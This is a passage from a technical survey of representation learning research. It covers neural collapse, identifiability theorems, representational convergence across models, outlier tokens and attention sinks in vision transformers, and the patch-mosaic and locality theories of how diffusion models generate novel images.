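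They also argue that collapse on training images is neither necessary nor sufficient for good test accuracy. A network that sees each image at most once never fits its training set perfectly, yet it can perform as well as one that does. A network could also collapse on its training images and still guess at random on new ones. A network trained on random labels comes close to this, because the labels contain nothing that could carry over to new images.

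Other researchers have found collapse beyond the training set. In AIhub's *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), researchers who had extended the original work reported that collapse also occurs on test images, but much more slowly. Yang and colleagues cite a study by Galanti and colleagues that found collapse on test images and on new classes. Hui and colleagues reply that this study does not meet their definition, which keeps the number of training images fixed and increases only the training time.

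The dispute is partly about what "collapse" means. Any classifier that improves with more data will tend to form tighter clusters of test images, because widely scattered embeddings lead to errors. Tighter clusters therefore accompany good generalisation without necessarily causing it. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* states that the features researchers have inspected in deep networks and in the visual cortex do not support neural collapse at all. Collapse depends on long training and on which images researchers inspect, so the disagreement may come partly from differences in these conditions.

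Complete collapse on new images would even be harmful if the embeddings were needed for another task. Suppose a network learns to separate five kinds of animal from five kinds of vehicle. If it maps every image to one of two points, no classifier using those embeddings can tell the ten kinds apart with more than 20% accuracy. Hui and colleagues trained networks on two such broad classes, saved them at various stages and then retrained them on the finer classes. The more collapsed networks did worse, but they had also spent longer learning the broad labels, so collapse may not be the cause.

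### What contrastive learning can recover

Identifiability theorems assume that a list of factors z, such as an object's size, position and colour, determines an image x = g(z). The encoder f receives only the image. The factors are identifiable if every encoder that reaches the lowest possible value of the objective recovers z, up to an ambiguity specified in the theorem.

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved such a result for contrastive training, which works as in CLIP except that the related pairs are usually two altered versions of one photograph instead of an image and its caption. The theorem assumes that:

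- the factors form a point on a sphere, and all points are equally likely;
- the factors z̃ of a related image lie near z, with a probability density proportional to exp(κ z · z̃), where a larger κ means closer pairs;
- different factors always produce different images;
- the encoder is flexible enough, has as many output dimensions as there are factors, and reaches the lowest objective with unlimited unrelated images.

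The proof begins by showing that the contrastive objective measures how well the similarity of two embeddings predicts which images are related. At the lowest value this prediction is perfect, so

f(x) · f(x̃) / τ = κ z · z̃

where τ is a constant in the objective. The encoder therefore preserves all dot products up to one scale factor. Any map of a sphere that does this is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, so the embedding equals the factors except for a rotation, a reflection and a change of scale.

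A rotation can still mix the factors. After a 45-degree rotation, one number in the embedding would be (size + brightness)/√2 and another would be (size − brightness)/√2. A linear probe can undo this, but no single number in the embedding stands for size.

To test the theorem, Zimmermann and colleagues drew ten factors at random and passed them through a fixed random network to produce artificial data. They then trained an encoder on these data. A linear regression on the encoder's output recovered 99.4% of the factors' variance, compared with 67.0% from the raw data. The result stayed above 98% when they replaced the assumed distributions with several others.

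Recovery failed when the data as a whole were more concentrated than the related pairs. Two unrelated images are then as similar as two related ones, so the objective provides no training signal. Recovering each factor separately was harder. A second theorem guarantees separate recovery, up to order, sign and scale, if the factors fill a box and the objective uses a suitable distance. With a matching objective, the score was between 98.6% and 99.9%. It fell to between 44% and 60% in an unbounded space where the real or the assumed distribution was the same in every direction, because the axes are then undetermined.

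Nobody knows the true factors behind ordinary photographs, so Zimmermann and colleagues made 3DIdent, a set of rendered images with shadows and changing light. They report that a contrastive objective derived from their theory can identify the factors behind these images.

### What classification can recover

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved a similar theorem for ordinary classification, even though class labels seem to contain much less information than pairs of related images. They assume that each class has a centre v on the sphere and that the factors z of its images scatter around v with density proportional to exp(κ v · z). They also assume, as before, that different factors produce different images.

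The central idea fits in one equation. The lowest cross-entropy requires the classifier to output the true probability of each class. If all classes are equally common, comparing the logarithms of these probabilities for classes c and a gives

κ(v_c − v_a) · z = β(w_c − w_a) · f(x)

where w is a class's weight vector and β a scale factor. Each pair of classes thus ties one combination of the factors to one combination of the numbers in the embedding. With enough classes in sufficiently varied directions, these equations determine f(x) as a linear function of z.

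This theorem leaves more ambiguity than the contrastive theorem, because an arbitrary linear function can stretch some directions more than others. It also requires more classes than factors. An embedding with 2,048 dimensions, as in a ResNet-50, would need at least 2,049 classes, about twice as many as ImageNet has.

Reizinger and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with 1,000 samples:

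| Change from the basic set-up (5 factors, 100 classes, κ = 10) | Variance of the factors recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| 10 factors | 97.2% |
| 20 factors | 82.1% |
| Only 10 classes | 97.5% |
| Much tighter classes (κ = 50) | 65.5% |
| Normal distribution within classes | 99.6% |
| Laplace distribution within classes | 85.4% |

The exact shape of the distribution can matter little, but tight classes or many factors cause large losses even when the data meet the assumptions. The theorem describes the minimum of the objective with unlimited data, and a real training run may be far from that. Photographs probably depend on many more than 20 factors.

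Reizinger and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained only to name the object in rendered images also encoded other factors, such as size. In one dataset, size predicted from the network's representation had a correlation of 0.99 with the true size, compared with 0.21 when predicted from the pixels. The gains were smaller on photographs of a real scene, where the correlation for one position factor was 0.71, compared with 0.44 from the pixels. The researchers mostly left out periodic factors such as orientation, which a network may represent along a curve.

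Linear probes on a ResNet-50 and a ViT trained on ImageNet also did better than chance for most of the properties that people had annotated in the photographs. This is weak support for the theorem, because the annotations are only stand-ins for the true factors, and because probes could read some properties, such as whether an image was darker than usual, from the pixels or from an untrained network.

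Contrastive learning in practice also differs from the theory in two ways, which Rusak and colleagues identified in 2024 and Reizinger and colleagues later noted. The theorem is about the output of the last layer, but developers usually discard the last few layers after training. Real images also form clusters instead of spreading evenly. Rusak and colleagues also proposed AnInfoNCE, an objective for the case where related images differ more in some factors than in others. Strong cropping, for example, changes an object's position much more than its category. AnInfoNCE recovered more information on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the embeddings became less accurate for classification.

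A model that recovers the factors behind familiar images may not recover them from unfamiliar ones. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott et al., 2021) tested more than 2,000 models trained using 17 learning methods, with and without labels. The models had to infer factors whose values were outside the training range, such as the size of large objects after training on small and medium ones, or appeared in new combinations. All the methods struggled. This is consistent with the theorems, which guarantee recovery only for images like those in training, but it limits what people can infer from them about robustness.

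### How an embedding can collapse and still contain the factors

*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a collapsed classifier as an encoder that turns each class into a single code word. *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (2024) similarly argues that a classifier that fits the right answer perfectly should ignore differences within a class if the answer does not depend on them. If so, an object's position could not be read from its embedding, but the probes were able to read it.

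One reason is that the two theories make different assumptions about labels. In the model of Reizinger and colleagues, the classes overlap, so the same factors could belong to a cow or a sheep, with different probabilities. Even the best classifier is therefore uncertain, by an amount that depends on the factors. It might give one image a 90% probability of being a cow and 10% of being a sheep, and another image 99% and 1%. The natural logarithms of the cow-to-sheep ratios are 2.2 and 4.6, so the two images must lie at different points along the line between the classes.

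Theories of collapse assume a finite set of training images, each with one definite label. The objective keeps falling as the probability of that label approaches 100% for every image. Once the network classifies every cow image as a cow with certainty, the ratios no longer contain information about how one cow differs from another. The poor recovery for tight classes fits this explanation, because such classes overlap less.

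Another reason is that collapse is incomplete in practice. Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five unrelated pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. The embeddings formed five tight clusters, as expected under collapse, but each contained two smaller clusters that matched the original classes. An algorithm separated these smaller clusters without using the original labels, and a linear probe trained on the result classified 93% of test images correctly into the ten classes. The same network trained on all ten labels is about as accurate.

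The images were the same as in ordinary training and only the labels had changed, so the extra structure must come from the images and how the network processes them. This structure was still there after 1,000 passes through the data. The collapse ratio misses it because it measures the size of the remaining variation, not how much information that variation carries. If two subclusters are 0.02 apart and each has a width of 0.002, a probe can separate them easily, even if the main clusters are 10 apart. However, dogs and airplanes look very different, and a continuous factor such as position may survive less well.

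Collapse also depends on the layer. In a preliminary experiment on handwritten digits, Hui and colleagues found that earlier layers collapsed less than the last layer, and later in training. An embedding from an earlier layer may therefore keep factors that the last layer has nearly lost.

The training objective also matters, because it determines which differences count as variation within a class. Reizinger and colleagues also analysed a method that gives each training image its own label, shared only with altered versions of that image. With these labels, complete collapse would erase the effects of cropping or recolouring a photograph of a cow, but not the differences between photographs of two different cows.

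Researchers could test the uncertainty explanation by rendering images with known factors and varying how often the same factors receive different labels. If the explanation is right, long training should destroy more information about the factors when the labels are certain than when they are mixed.

### Do networks converge on the same representation?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that differently trained models become more alike as they become more capable because they approach a shared statistical model of reality. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that the hypothesis treats images and text as projections of one underlying world. A good vision model and a good language model should then represent a photograph and its caption similarly, even if the models were trained separately.

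The embeddings of two models can have different numbers of dimensions, so researchers compare relations between images instead of the vectors themselves. One measure is mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap. Researchers list the k images closest to a given image in each model, then calculate the share that appear in both lists. If k is 10 and the lists have four images in common, the overlap is 0.4. Among 1,000 images, chance would give about 0.01.

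Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all pairs of images. For each model, it makes a table of the similarity between every two images, after subtracting the average embedding. It then calculates

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where K and L are the two tables. A value of 1 means that the tables are identical up to scale. Another method, which *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes as a rigorous test of whether representations are interchangeable, is stitching. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the late layers of another and check whether the combination still works.

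These measures can give very different results. Suppose one model places six images on a line in three close pairs, at 0 and 1, 10 and 11, and 20 and 21. A second model swaps the positions of the last two pairs. Every image has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap for k = 1 is 100%. But the CKA is only 0.25, because the models differ in which pairs are far apart.

Similarity scores can also rise without any real convergence. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that model size and the way researchers combine scores from different layers both inflate similarity. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons, whereas two 48-layer models allow 2,304 and so have more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues corrected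 for this by recalculating the scores after shuffling which embedding belongs to which image. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the rise of CKA with model size then largely disappeared, but neighbour overlap still rose clearly. Larger models seem to be more alike in which images they place close together, but not in the distances between them.

In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues questioned half of this conclusion in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They showed that correcting the best score over many layers can itself remove the trend in CKA. The missing trend is therefore not good evidence against convergence of the overall geometry, and they regard that question as open. Agreement between neighbours is better supported.

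Architecture is another confound. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured an average CKA of 0.612 between trained language models and 0.864 between untrained ones. A high CKA between trained transformers therefore does not show that learning made them similar. These numbers may not hold for vision models, but an untrained control would be just as useful there.

The claim also needs a definition of "the same". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that if any linear transformation is allowed when matching two models' embeddings, agreement on a small sample can be trivial. With 1,000 images and embeddings of 2,048 dimensions, for example, a linear map can usually turn one set of embeddings into any other exactly. Agreement also depends on which images are chosen, since two models may agree on animals and differ on medical scans. *Representation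 Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to.

### How far identifiability explains convergence

If two encoders both recover the same factors up to a linear transformation, so that f₁(x) = A₁z and f₂(x) = A₂z, then

f₂(x) = A₂A₁⁻¹ f₁(x)

and a linear map connects the two models. Reizinger and colleagues suggest that results of this kind could explain the Platonic hypothesis.

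However, the theorems predict different degrees of agreement. Two contrastive models that met all the assumptions would differ only by a rotation, a reflection and a change of scale, so they would agree on neighbours and relative distances. Two classifiers could differ by any invertible linear map, which can change the neighbours. Suppose one classifier places image A at (0, 0), image B at (1, 0) and image C at (0, 2), so B is A's nearest neighbour. If the second classifier stretches this arrangement horizontally by a factor of three, B moves to (3, 0) and C becomes A's nearest neighbour.

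Neither theorem predicts the pattern that Gröger and colleagues reported, in which neighbours match across models but distances do not. Mild distortions could produce it, since they would leave most close neighbours in place but add up over longer distances. But the theorems do not specify how large the distortions should be in a model that only approximately meets their assumptions.

The agreement between vision and language models is even harder to explain by identifiability. A caption such as "a cow on a beach" fits many photographs that differ in lighting and viewpoint. No encoder could recover the lighting or viewpoint from the caption, so identifiability could at most explain agreement on what images and captions share.

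Agreement between models also doesn't prove that they have recovered the structure of the world. Reizinger and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Roeder and colleagues that models trained with certain objectives learn linearly related representations. That proof relates the models only to each other, not to the true factors. Neural collapse is a simpler example. Two fully collapsed classifiers trained on the same images and labels have the same geometry up to rotation and scale, so their CKA on those images is 1 even if the labels are random. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) therefore adopts a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models may converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their data.

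Researchers could test this directly by training several contrastive models and several classifiers on the same rendered images, with the same architecture, and comparing models within each group. If identifiability is the cause, the contrastive models should agree on distances, while the classifiers should agree fully only after a linear map. Both groups should agree less when the images violate the assumptions. Shi and colleagues found, in thousands of training runs, that the objective and the training procedure determine which kinds of agreement appear reliably.

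## Outlier tokens in vision transformers

Neural collapse and the identifiability theorems concern the single vector that represents a whole image. A ViT also computes a vector for every patch, and engineers use these vectors for dense prediction, the task of estimating something at each point of the image, such as the type of object or its distance. In many ViTs, a few patch vectors are far longer than the rest. These outlier tokens usually lie in plain background, such as sky, where there is little to encode. Researchers found a way to remove them before they knew which units produce them, and they still disagree about why training creates those units.

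### Long vectors in empty places

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, came across the outliers when an algorithm that finds objects from patch vectors worked well with the original DINO but badly with DINOv2. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch vectors had a norm (length) below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These long vectors emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. Only the three largest of the six DINOv2 sizes had them. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DeiT-III, a ViT trained on labels, had them even at the smaller "base" size, while the original DINO had none.

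The patches that became outliers closely resembled their four neighbours, so the network could discard their content without losing much information. Results from linear probes suggested that it did discard this content. A probe predicted a patch's position correctly 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8% of the time from an outlier. Outliers contained more information about the image as a whole. On a set of aircraft photographs, a probe identified the type of aircraft in 79.1% of cases from one outlier token and in 17.1% from one ordinary token. On ImageNet the gap was much smaller (69.0% against 65.8%).

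Darcet and colleagues proposed that large, well-trained networks learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. If so, spare tokens should make this reuse unnecessary. They retrained three models with extra tokens called registers, which start with the same learned values for every image and are thrown away at the end. The outliers disappeared from the patches in all three models. The attention maps, which show how much the class token draws from each patch, lost their bright spots in the background. The effect on performance was uneven:

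| Model | Segmentation score without / with registers | Objects located without / with registers |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 38.9 / 39.1 | 11.7% / 27.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 26.6 / 26.7 | 38.8% / 37.1% |
| DINOv2 | 46.6 / 47.9 | 35.3% / 55.4% |

The segmentation score measures how well predicted regions overlap the true ones in the ADE20K scene dataset. Even DINOv2's gain on this score may not be reliable, since *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) lists 45.7 for a DINOv2 model without registers and 45.6 for one with four.

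In a model with one register, a probe on the register identified 71.1% of the aircraft, nearly as many as a probe on the outliers of a model without registers (73.3%). The register evidently stored the information that the outliers would otherwise have stored. But the network may not use this information, so storing it may not be the outliers' main function.

### The neurons that make the outliers

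Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the outliers to specific neurons. After attention, each layer of a ViT passes every token separately through a small network. In a base-size OpenCLIP model, the long vectors appeared after this step in layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active at the outlier positions. The researchers then searched the earlier layers for the neurons with the highest average activation at those positions, and named them register neurons.

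They then copied each register neuron's highest activation to a token of their choice and set the neuron to zero at every other token. The outliers moved to the chosen token. The same procedure with random neurons had little effect, even when the researchers gave those neurons the register neurons' high activations. This is strong evidence that the register neurons determine where outliers form.

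Moving the activations to an added token, initially all zeros, produced a register without retraining. In a large DINOv2 model, this raised the share of objects located from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a model trained with registers.

Another experiment bears more directly on the storage hypothesis. When Jiang and colleagues silenced the register neurons without adding a token, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then added a fixed entry for attention to draw from, averaged over 1,000 images, and accuracy returned to 71.3%. The entry was the same for every image, so it could not store anything about a particular one. For this model and task, reproducing the outliers' constant effect on attention was enough to restore accuracy.

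Larger models seem to use the image-specific content too. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, studied DINOv2 models with registers and let the class token in the last layer draw on either the patches or the registers alone. In the small and base models, the patches alone nearly reproduced the usual relations between images. In the giant model, the registers alone came closer than the patches did, which would be unlikely if they contributed the same thing for every image. A clean attention map of such a model can therefore be misleading, because much of the final output comes from tokens that the map leaves out.

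### Repeating the study on other networks

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, tested the original claims on more networks. For the probes, they counted the longest 2% of each model's tokens as outliers. Every model has some by this definition, so they included a small DINOv2 without visible outliers for comparison. Each cell gives the probe's accuracy on ordinary tokens, then on outliers:

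| Network | Position of the patch | ImageNet class |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 45.5% / 7.6% | 50.0% / 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP, base | 6.8% / 8.2% | 59.2% / 69.5% |
| DeiT-III, medium | 7.5% / 7.1% | 69.2% / 79.0% |
| DINOv2, small | 28.1% / 19.2% | 55.6% / 57.0% |
| Swin, small | 19.4% / 13.4% | 74.1% / 76.2% |
| PVT, b2 | 37.8% / 100% | 69.3% / 63.5% |

In all three standard ViTs with visible outliers, the outliers contained more information about the whole image than other tokens and formed where neighbouring patches look alike. The loss of position information was clear only in the giant DINOv2, because the other two networks encoded little about position in any token. In those two, it was still harder to reconstruct a patch's pixels from outlier tokens than from other tokens.

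Swin and PVT are hierarchical transformers, which limit attention or progressively merge patches. PVT's outliers held less information about the image's class than its ordinary tokens did. The outliers' perfect score on position could simply mean that they always occur in the same place.

Model size was a poor predictor of outlier length, because a base-size OpenCLIP had longer outliers than a much larger version. Bright spots in an attention map do not always mark long vectors. In the large DINOv2, some patches received a great deal of attention although their vectors were not unusually long. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (2025) found that the unusual tokens in two CLIP models were generally shorter than their neighbours.

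Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed that registers clean up DINOv2's attention maps and slightly raise its accuracy on ImageNet. But accuracy rose by half a percentage point even in the small model, which had no visible outliers to remove, so the accuracy gain probably has another cause.

### Where attention goes when there is nothing to add

Another theory starts from the arithmetic of attention. Each layer contains several attention heads working in parallel. To update a token, a head gives every token i a score sᵢ and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

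aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

An attention head adds Σ aᵢvᵢ to the token being updated, where aᵢ is the weight on token i and vᵢ is the value the head computes from that token. The weights sum to one, so the head cannot give every token zero weight.

Suppose an image has three tokens, for a cow, grass and sky, with values of 2, 1 and 0. An attention head responds to wheels, but the image has none, so the best update is zero. If all the scores are 0, each weight is 1/3 and the update is (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1. Lowering every score to −10 leaves the weights unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. But if only the score for sky rises from 0 to 5, sky receives 98.7% of the weight and the update shrinks to 0.02. The sky token has become an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of the attention from many others.

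*Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) used this idea to explain outliers. Softmax weights never reach zero, so training keeps pushing the sink's score higher. The network also rescales every token before attention, so a token needs extremely large numbers in the preceding layer to stand out after rescaling. In a small ViT, the researchers found a head that gave most of its weight to background outliers, whose values were smaller than those of other patches. Darcet and colleagues had noticed something similar in OpenCLIP, where the outliers seemed to be missing from the values. The object-finding algorithm used those values, which may be why registers did not help it with that model.

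As a remedy, Bondarenko and colleagues stretched the weights and cut them off at zero and one:

new weight = clip(1.03a − 0.03, 0, 1)

Any weight below about 2.9% now becomes exactly zero. In the example, a score of 3.5 for sky is enough to give the cow and the grass zero weight, so raising it further during training brings no benefit. In the language model BERT, this change reduced the largest activation from 735 to 20 without harming performance. Bondarenko and colleagues report that their methods also reduce outliers in ViTs.

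*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention must form a sink to do well on an artificial task that depends on a trigger token. A model with ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to one, solved the task without a sink. This shows that requiring the weights to sum to one can cause sinks, but the task did not involve images.

### Sinks that do nothing and sinks that broadcast

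Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, tested the theory in vision. They distinguish sinks that let a head do nothing from broadcast sinks, which send the same vector to many tokens. Both look the same in an attention map, but a do-nothing sink must have a small value. If a sink receives at least 1 − ε of the weight, the update is no longer than δ and no value is longer than V, then

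length of the sink's value ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and V = 1, the limit is 0.063.

The giant DINOv2 had both kinds of sink. Do-nothing sinks, whose values were less than a fifth of the usual length, were concentrated in its early and middle layers, and broadcast sinks in its deeper ones. In experiments on pretrained ViTs, setting a do-nothing sink's value to zero barely changed the final patch vectors, but replacing it with an ordinary token's value disrupted them. Setting a broadcast sink's value to zero had a large effect, while swapping in the sink value from another image had a much smaller one. What broadcast sinks sent to the patches was therefore mostly the same for every image. This is compatible with Lappe and Giese's result, which concerned the class token.

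In a DINOv2 model with registers, most of the sinks in the registers did nothing, and a smaller group broadcast information. Registers therefore relocate both kinds of sink but do not remove the need for them.

If heads form do-nothing sinks only because they cannot switch themselves off, adding a switch should eliminate these sinks. Fesser and colleagues trained a large ViT with and without a gate, a learned factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies each head's output. With the gate, do-nothing sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. The fall is weak evidence, because each version was trained only once and, under a stricter definition of a sink, even the version without the gate had almost no do-nothing sinks. Broadcast sinks rose under every definition they tried, and the need to place unused attention somewhere cannot explain this rise.

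Separate experiments, with three runs per version, also suggest that registers do more than absorb unused attention. Registers alone raised the segmentation score from 16.6 to 18.7, gates alone raised it to 18.6, and both together raised it to 20.0. Siméoni and colleagues similarly found that registers removed the outliers from DINOv3, their model of about 7 billion weights, while a change to the attention mechanism left some in place.

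The tokens that store information can also be different from the ones with extreme length. In an image generator studied in *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), probes identified the image's class with about 90% accuracy from some registers but only about 2% from the longest ones.

### Why training produces them

A token can be an attention sink without being an unusually long vector, because a head's own weights can give it a high score. In language models, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, separated sinks from extreme activations by changing where the network rescales its tokens. An explanation of sinks therefore does not by itself explain long vectors.

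Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, propose that the length protects training. Many tokens attend to a sink, so large gradients flow back to it. Rescaling divides the gradient by roughly the token's length, so a token ten times as long receives about a tenth as much. When they reduced these gradients directly, the extreme activations shrank but the sinks remained. Their models let each token attend only to earlier ones, unlike standard ViTs, so the result may not carry over. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points to weight decay and the optimiser instead.

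Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, blame what they call lazy aggregation, in which the many background patches absorb information about the object because image-level labels do not indicate where it is and attention is unrestricted. For each image, they found the patch whose vector was most similar to the class token and checked whether that patch lay inside a box around the object. The patch was inside the box for 68.4% of images in a ResNet, 42.7% in a ViT and 41.5% in a ViT with registers. Registers therefore removed the long vectors but not the bias towards the background.

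Restricting attention to small windows in every layer of a small ViT raised this score from 50.1% to 59.8%, as their account predicts, although ImageNet accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. Larger patches also raised the score, from 44% to 52%, but this result is less convincing because they reduced the share of background tokens by about 10%, so a randomly chosen patch would also have landed on the object more often.

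Shi and colleagues regard long vectors as a late symptom of lazy aggregation, but neither lazy aggregation nor softmax attention is sufficient to produce them. The original DINO uses softmax attention and has the same bias towards the background, with a score of 45.3%, yet it has no long vectors. The smaller DINOv2 models without outliers also use softmax attention. The training method, model size and length of training all seem to matter, but Darcet and colleagues could not determine which aspects of training were responsible, and Baxevanakis and colleagues still considered the cause unknown in 2026.

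## Why image generators make new images instead of copies

Theories of neural collapse and identifiability describe a network that has fully minimized its training objective. For a diffusion model, theorists can calculate this minimizer exactly, and it can only reproduce training images. Real diffusion models often make pictures that resemble none of their training images, so something keeps them from reaching the minimum. Researchers have looked for the reason in the architecture, the statistics of the images and the length of training.

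### Denoising and the score function

To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise of strength σ to an image x and gives the noisy image y to the network, which estimates x. Training minimizes the average of ‖x − f(y)‖², where f(y) is the estimate. Many clean images could have led to the same y, so the estimate with the lowest expected error is their average, weighted by each one's probability given y.

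Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, explain how a denoiser becomes a generator. If p(y) is the probability density of noisy images, the score function is the gradient of log p(y). It points in the direction in which noisy images become more probable fastest. For the best possible denoiser, a formula from the middle of the twentieth century gives

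score(y) = (f(y) − y) / σ²

A network that has learned to denoise therefore also estimates the score. To make an image, a program moves pure noise step by step in the direction of the score while σ shrinks to zero.

If the training set is finite, the ideal denoiser averages over the training images alone:

f(y) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Suppose two training images have one pixel each, one black (0) and one white (1), and the noisy pixel has a value of 0.6. With σ = 1, the weights are 0.475 for black and 0.525 for white, so the estimate is a grey of 0.525. With σ = 0.1, the white image has a weight above 0.9999, and the estimate is almost white. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes this as a feedback loop. As the generated image gets closer to one training image, that training image gets more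 weight, which moves the generated image closer still, until the noise is gone and the result is a copy.

A classifier can fit all its training labels and still do well on new images, but a generator that fits its training data perfectly only reproduces it. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, therefore split a generator's success into novelty, meaning that its images are not copies, and fidelity, meaning that they look as if they came from the same source as the real ones. A program that outputs pure noise achieves only novelty, and one that outputs its training images achieves only fidelity. An imperfect fit explains why a generator's images are new, but most imperfect fits would produce rubbish, so an explanation also has to account for fidelity.

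### Different training images, nearly the same pictures

Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained pairs of networks on non-overlapping sets of face photographs. The networks were U-Nets, which are CNNs that shrink an image in stages and then enlarge it again. Both networks in a pair generated images from the same starting noise. With up to 100 training images each, they produced near-copies of their own training images. With 1,000, the results still resembled a training image but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly the same face, which didn't resemble any image in either training set.

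The two networks had no training photographs in common, so they cannot both have copied the face they produced. They must have missed the ideal in the same way. Their agreement does not guarantee fidelity, because two networks with the same architecture could make the same mistakes.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues found one such shared tendency. Their trained networks removed noise by breaking each image into wave-like patterns that follow its contours and keeping the strong ones, which suits photographs. When the researchers trained networks on artificial images better suited to other patterns, the networks still partly used the wave-like ones. Some of a denoiser's behavior must therefore come from the network or its training rather than from the images.

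### A mosaic of patches

Kamb and Ganguli looked for the cause in two properties of CNNs. The first is locality, which means that each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it. The second is equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, because a CNN applies the same filters everywhere. They worked out the best denoiser that has both properties. It has the same form as the ideal one, with patches in place of whole images:

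f(y) at a pixel = Σ wᵢcᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖patch of y − patchᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

The sum runs over all the patches in the training images, and cᵢ is the central pixel of patch i. With equivariance alone, the model can generate only shifted copies of training images. With locality alone, it can combine parts of different images, but each part must keep its original position. With both, it can place a patch from anywhere in the training set anywhere in the new image.

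The feedback loop now works separately in each neighbourhood, so distant parts of the picture can come to resemble different training images. Kamb and Ganguli prove that, once the noise is gone, every pixel has the same value as the centre pixel of the training patch most similar to its surroundings. They call the result a patch mosaic.

The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. Every pixel in a generated image must then have the majority colour of the patch centred on it. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide satisfy this rule, because at least six of the nine pixels in each patch match the central one. Stripes one pixel wide break it. An image 32 pixels wide whose left and right edges join up can have about 4.9 million permitted patterns of vertical stripes alone.

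Kamb and Ganguli tested whether their theory could predict individual images, which is much harder than predicting an average. They gave their model and a trained CNN the same starting noise and compared the finished images using r², which is 1 if the prediction accounts for all the variation in pixel values. The median r² was 0.90 for both a ResNet and a U-Net trained on CIFAR-10. On handwritten digits it was 0.94 for the ResNet and 0.89 for the U-Net, and on faces it was 0.96 and 0.90.

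The model even reproduced the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on pictures of clothes sometimes generated trousers with three legs, and the model often did so too when it started from the same noise. Late in the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so distant parts of the image develop separately and nothing in the calculation keeps track of how many legs there are already.

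The agreement is impressive, but the model needs a patch size for each noise level, and Kamb and Ganguli fitted these sizes to the trained networks. One number per noise level cannot contain the details of a picture, so fitting alone cannot explain the match. However, why the patches have these sizes remains unexplained. The networks in the main tests also lacked attention, which most large image generators use. For a U-Net with attention, the model's median r² on CIFAR-10 was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser. This network often seemed to turn the mosaic into a recognisable object on a smoother background.

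Another difficulty is that a U-Net's design does not force it to be local. The ResNet in these tests could use at most 17 by 17 pixels of a 32 by 32 image for each output pixel, but the U-Net could use the whole image. If the U-Net relied on small patches anyway, it must have learned to do so.

### Locality from the statistics of images

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that the training images are the source of locality. They start from the best linear denoiser, known as the Wiener filter. It splits the variation among images into independent directions, called principal components, and multiplies each one by

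variance / (variance + σ²)

Directions in which images vary a lot pass through almost unchanged, while those in which the noise dominates shrink towards zero.

A case with two pixels shows how this leads to locality. Suppose each pixel has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The two directions are then the pixels' shared variation, with a variance of 1.8, and their difference, with a variance of 0.2. If σ² = 1, the filter multiplies these by 0.64 and 0.17, and its estimate of the first pixel is

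0.40 × first noisy pixel + 0.24 × second noisy pixel

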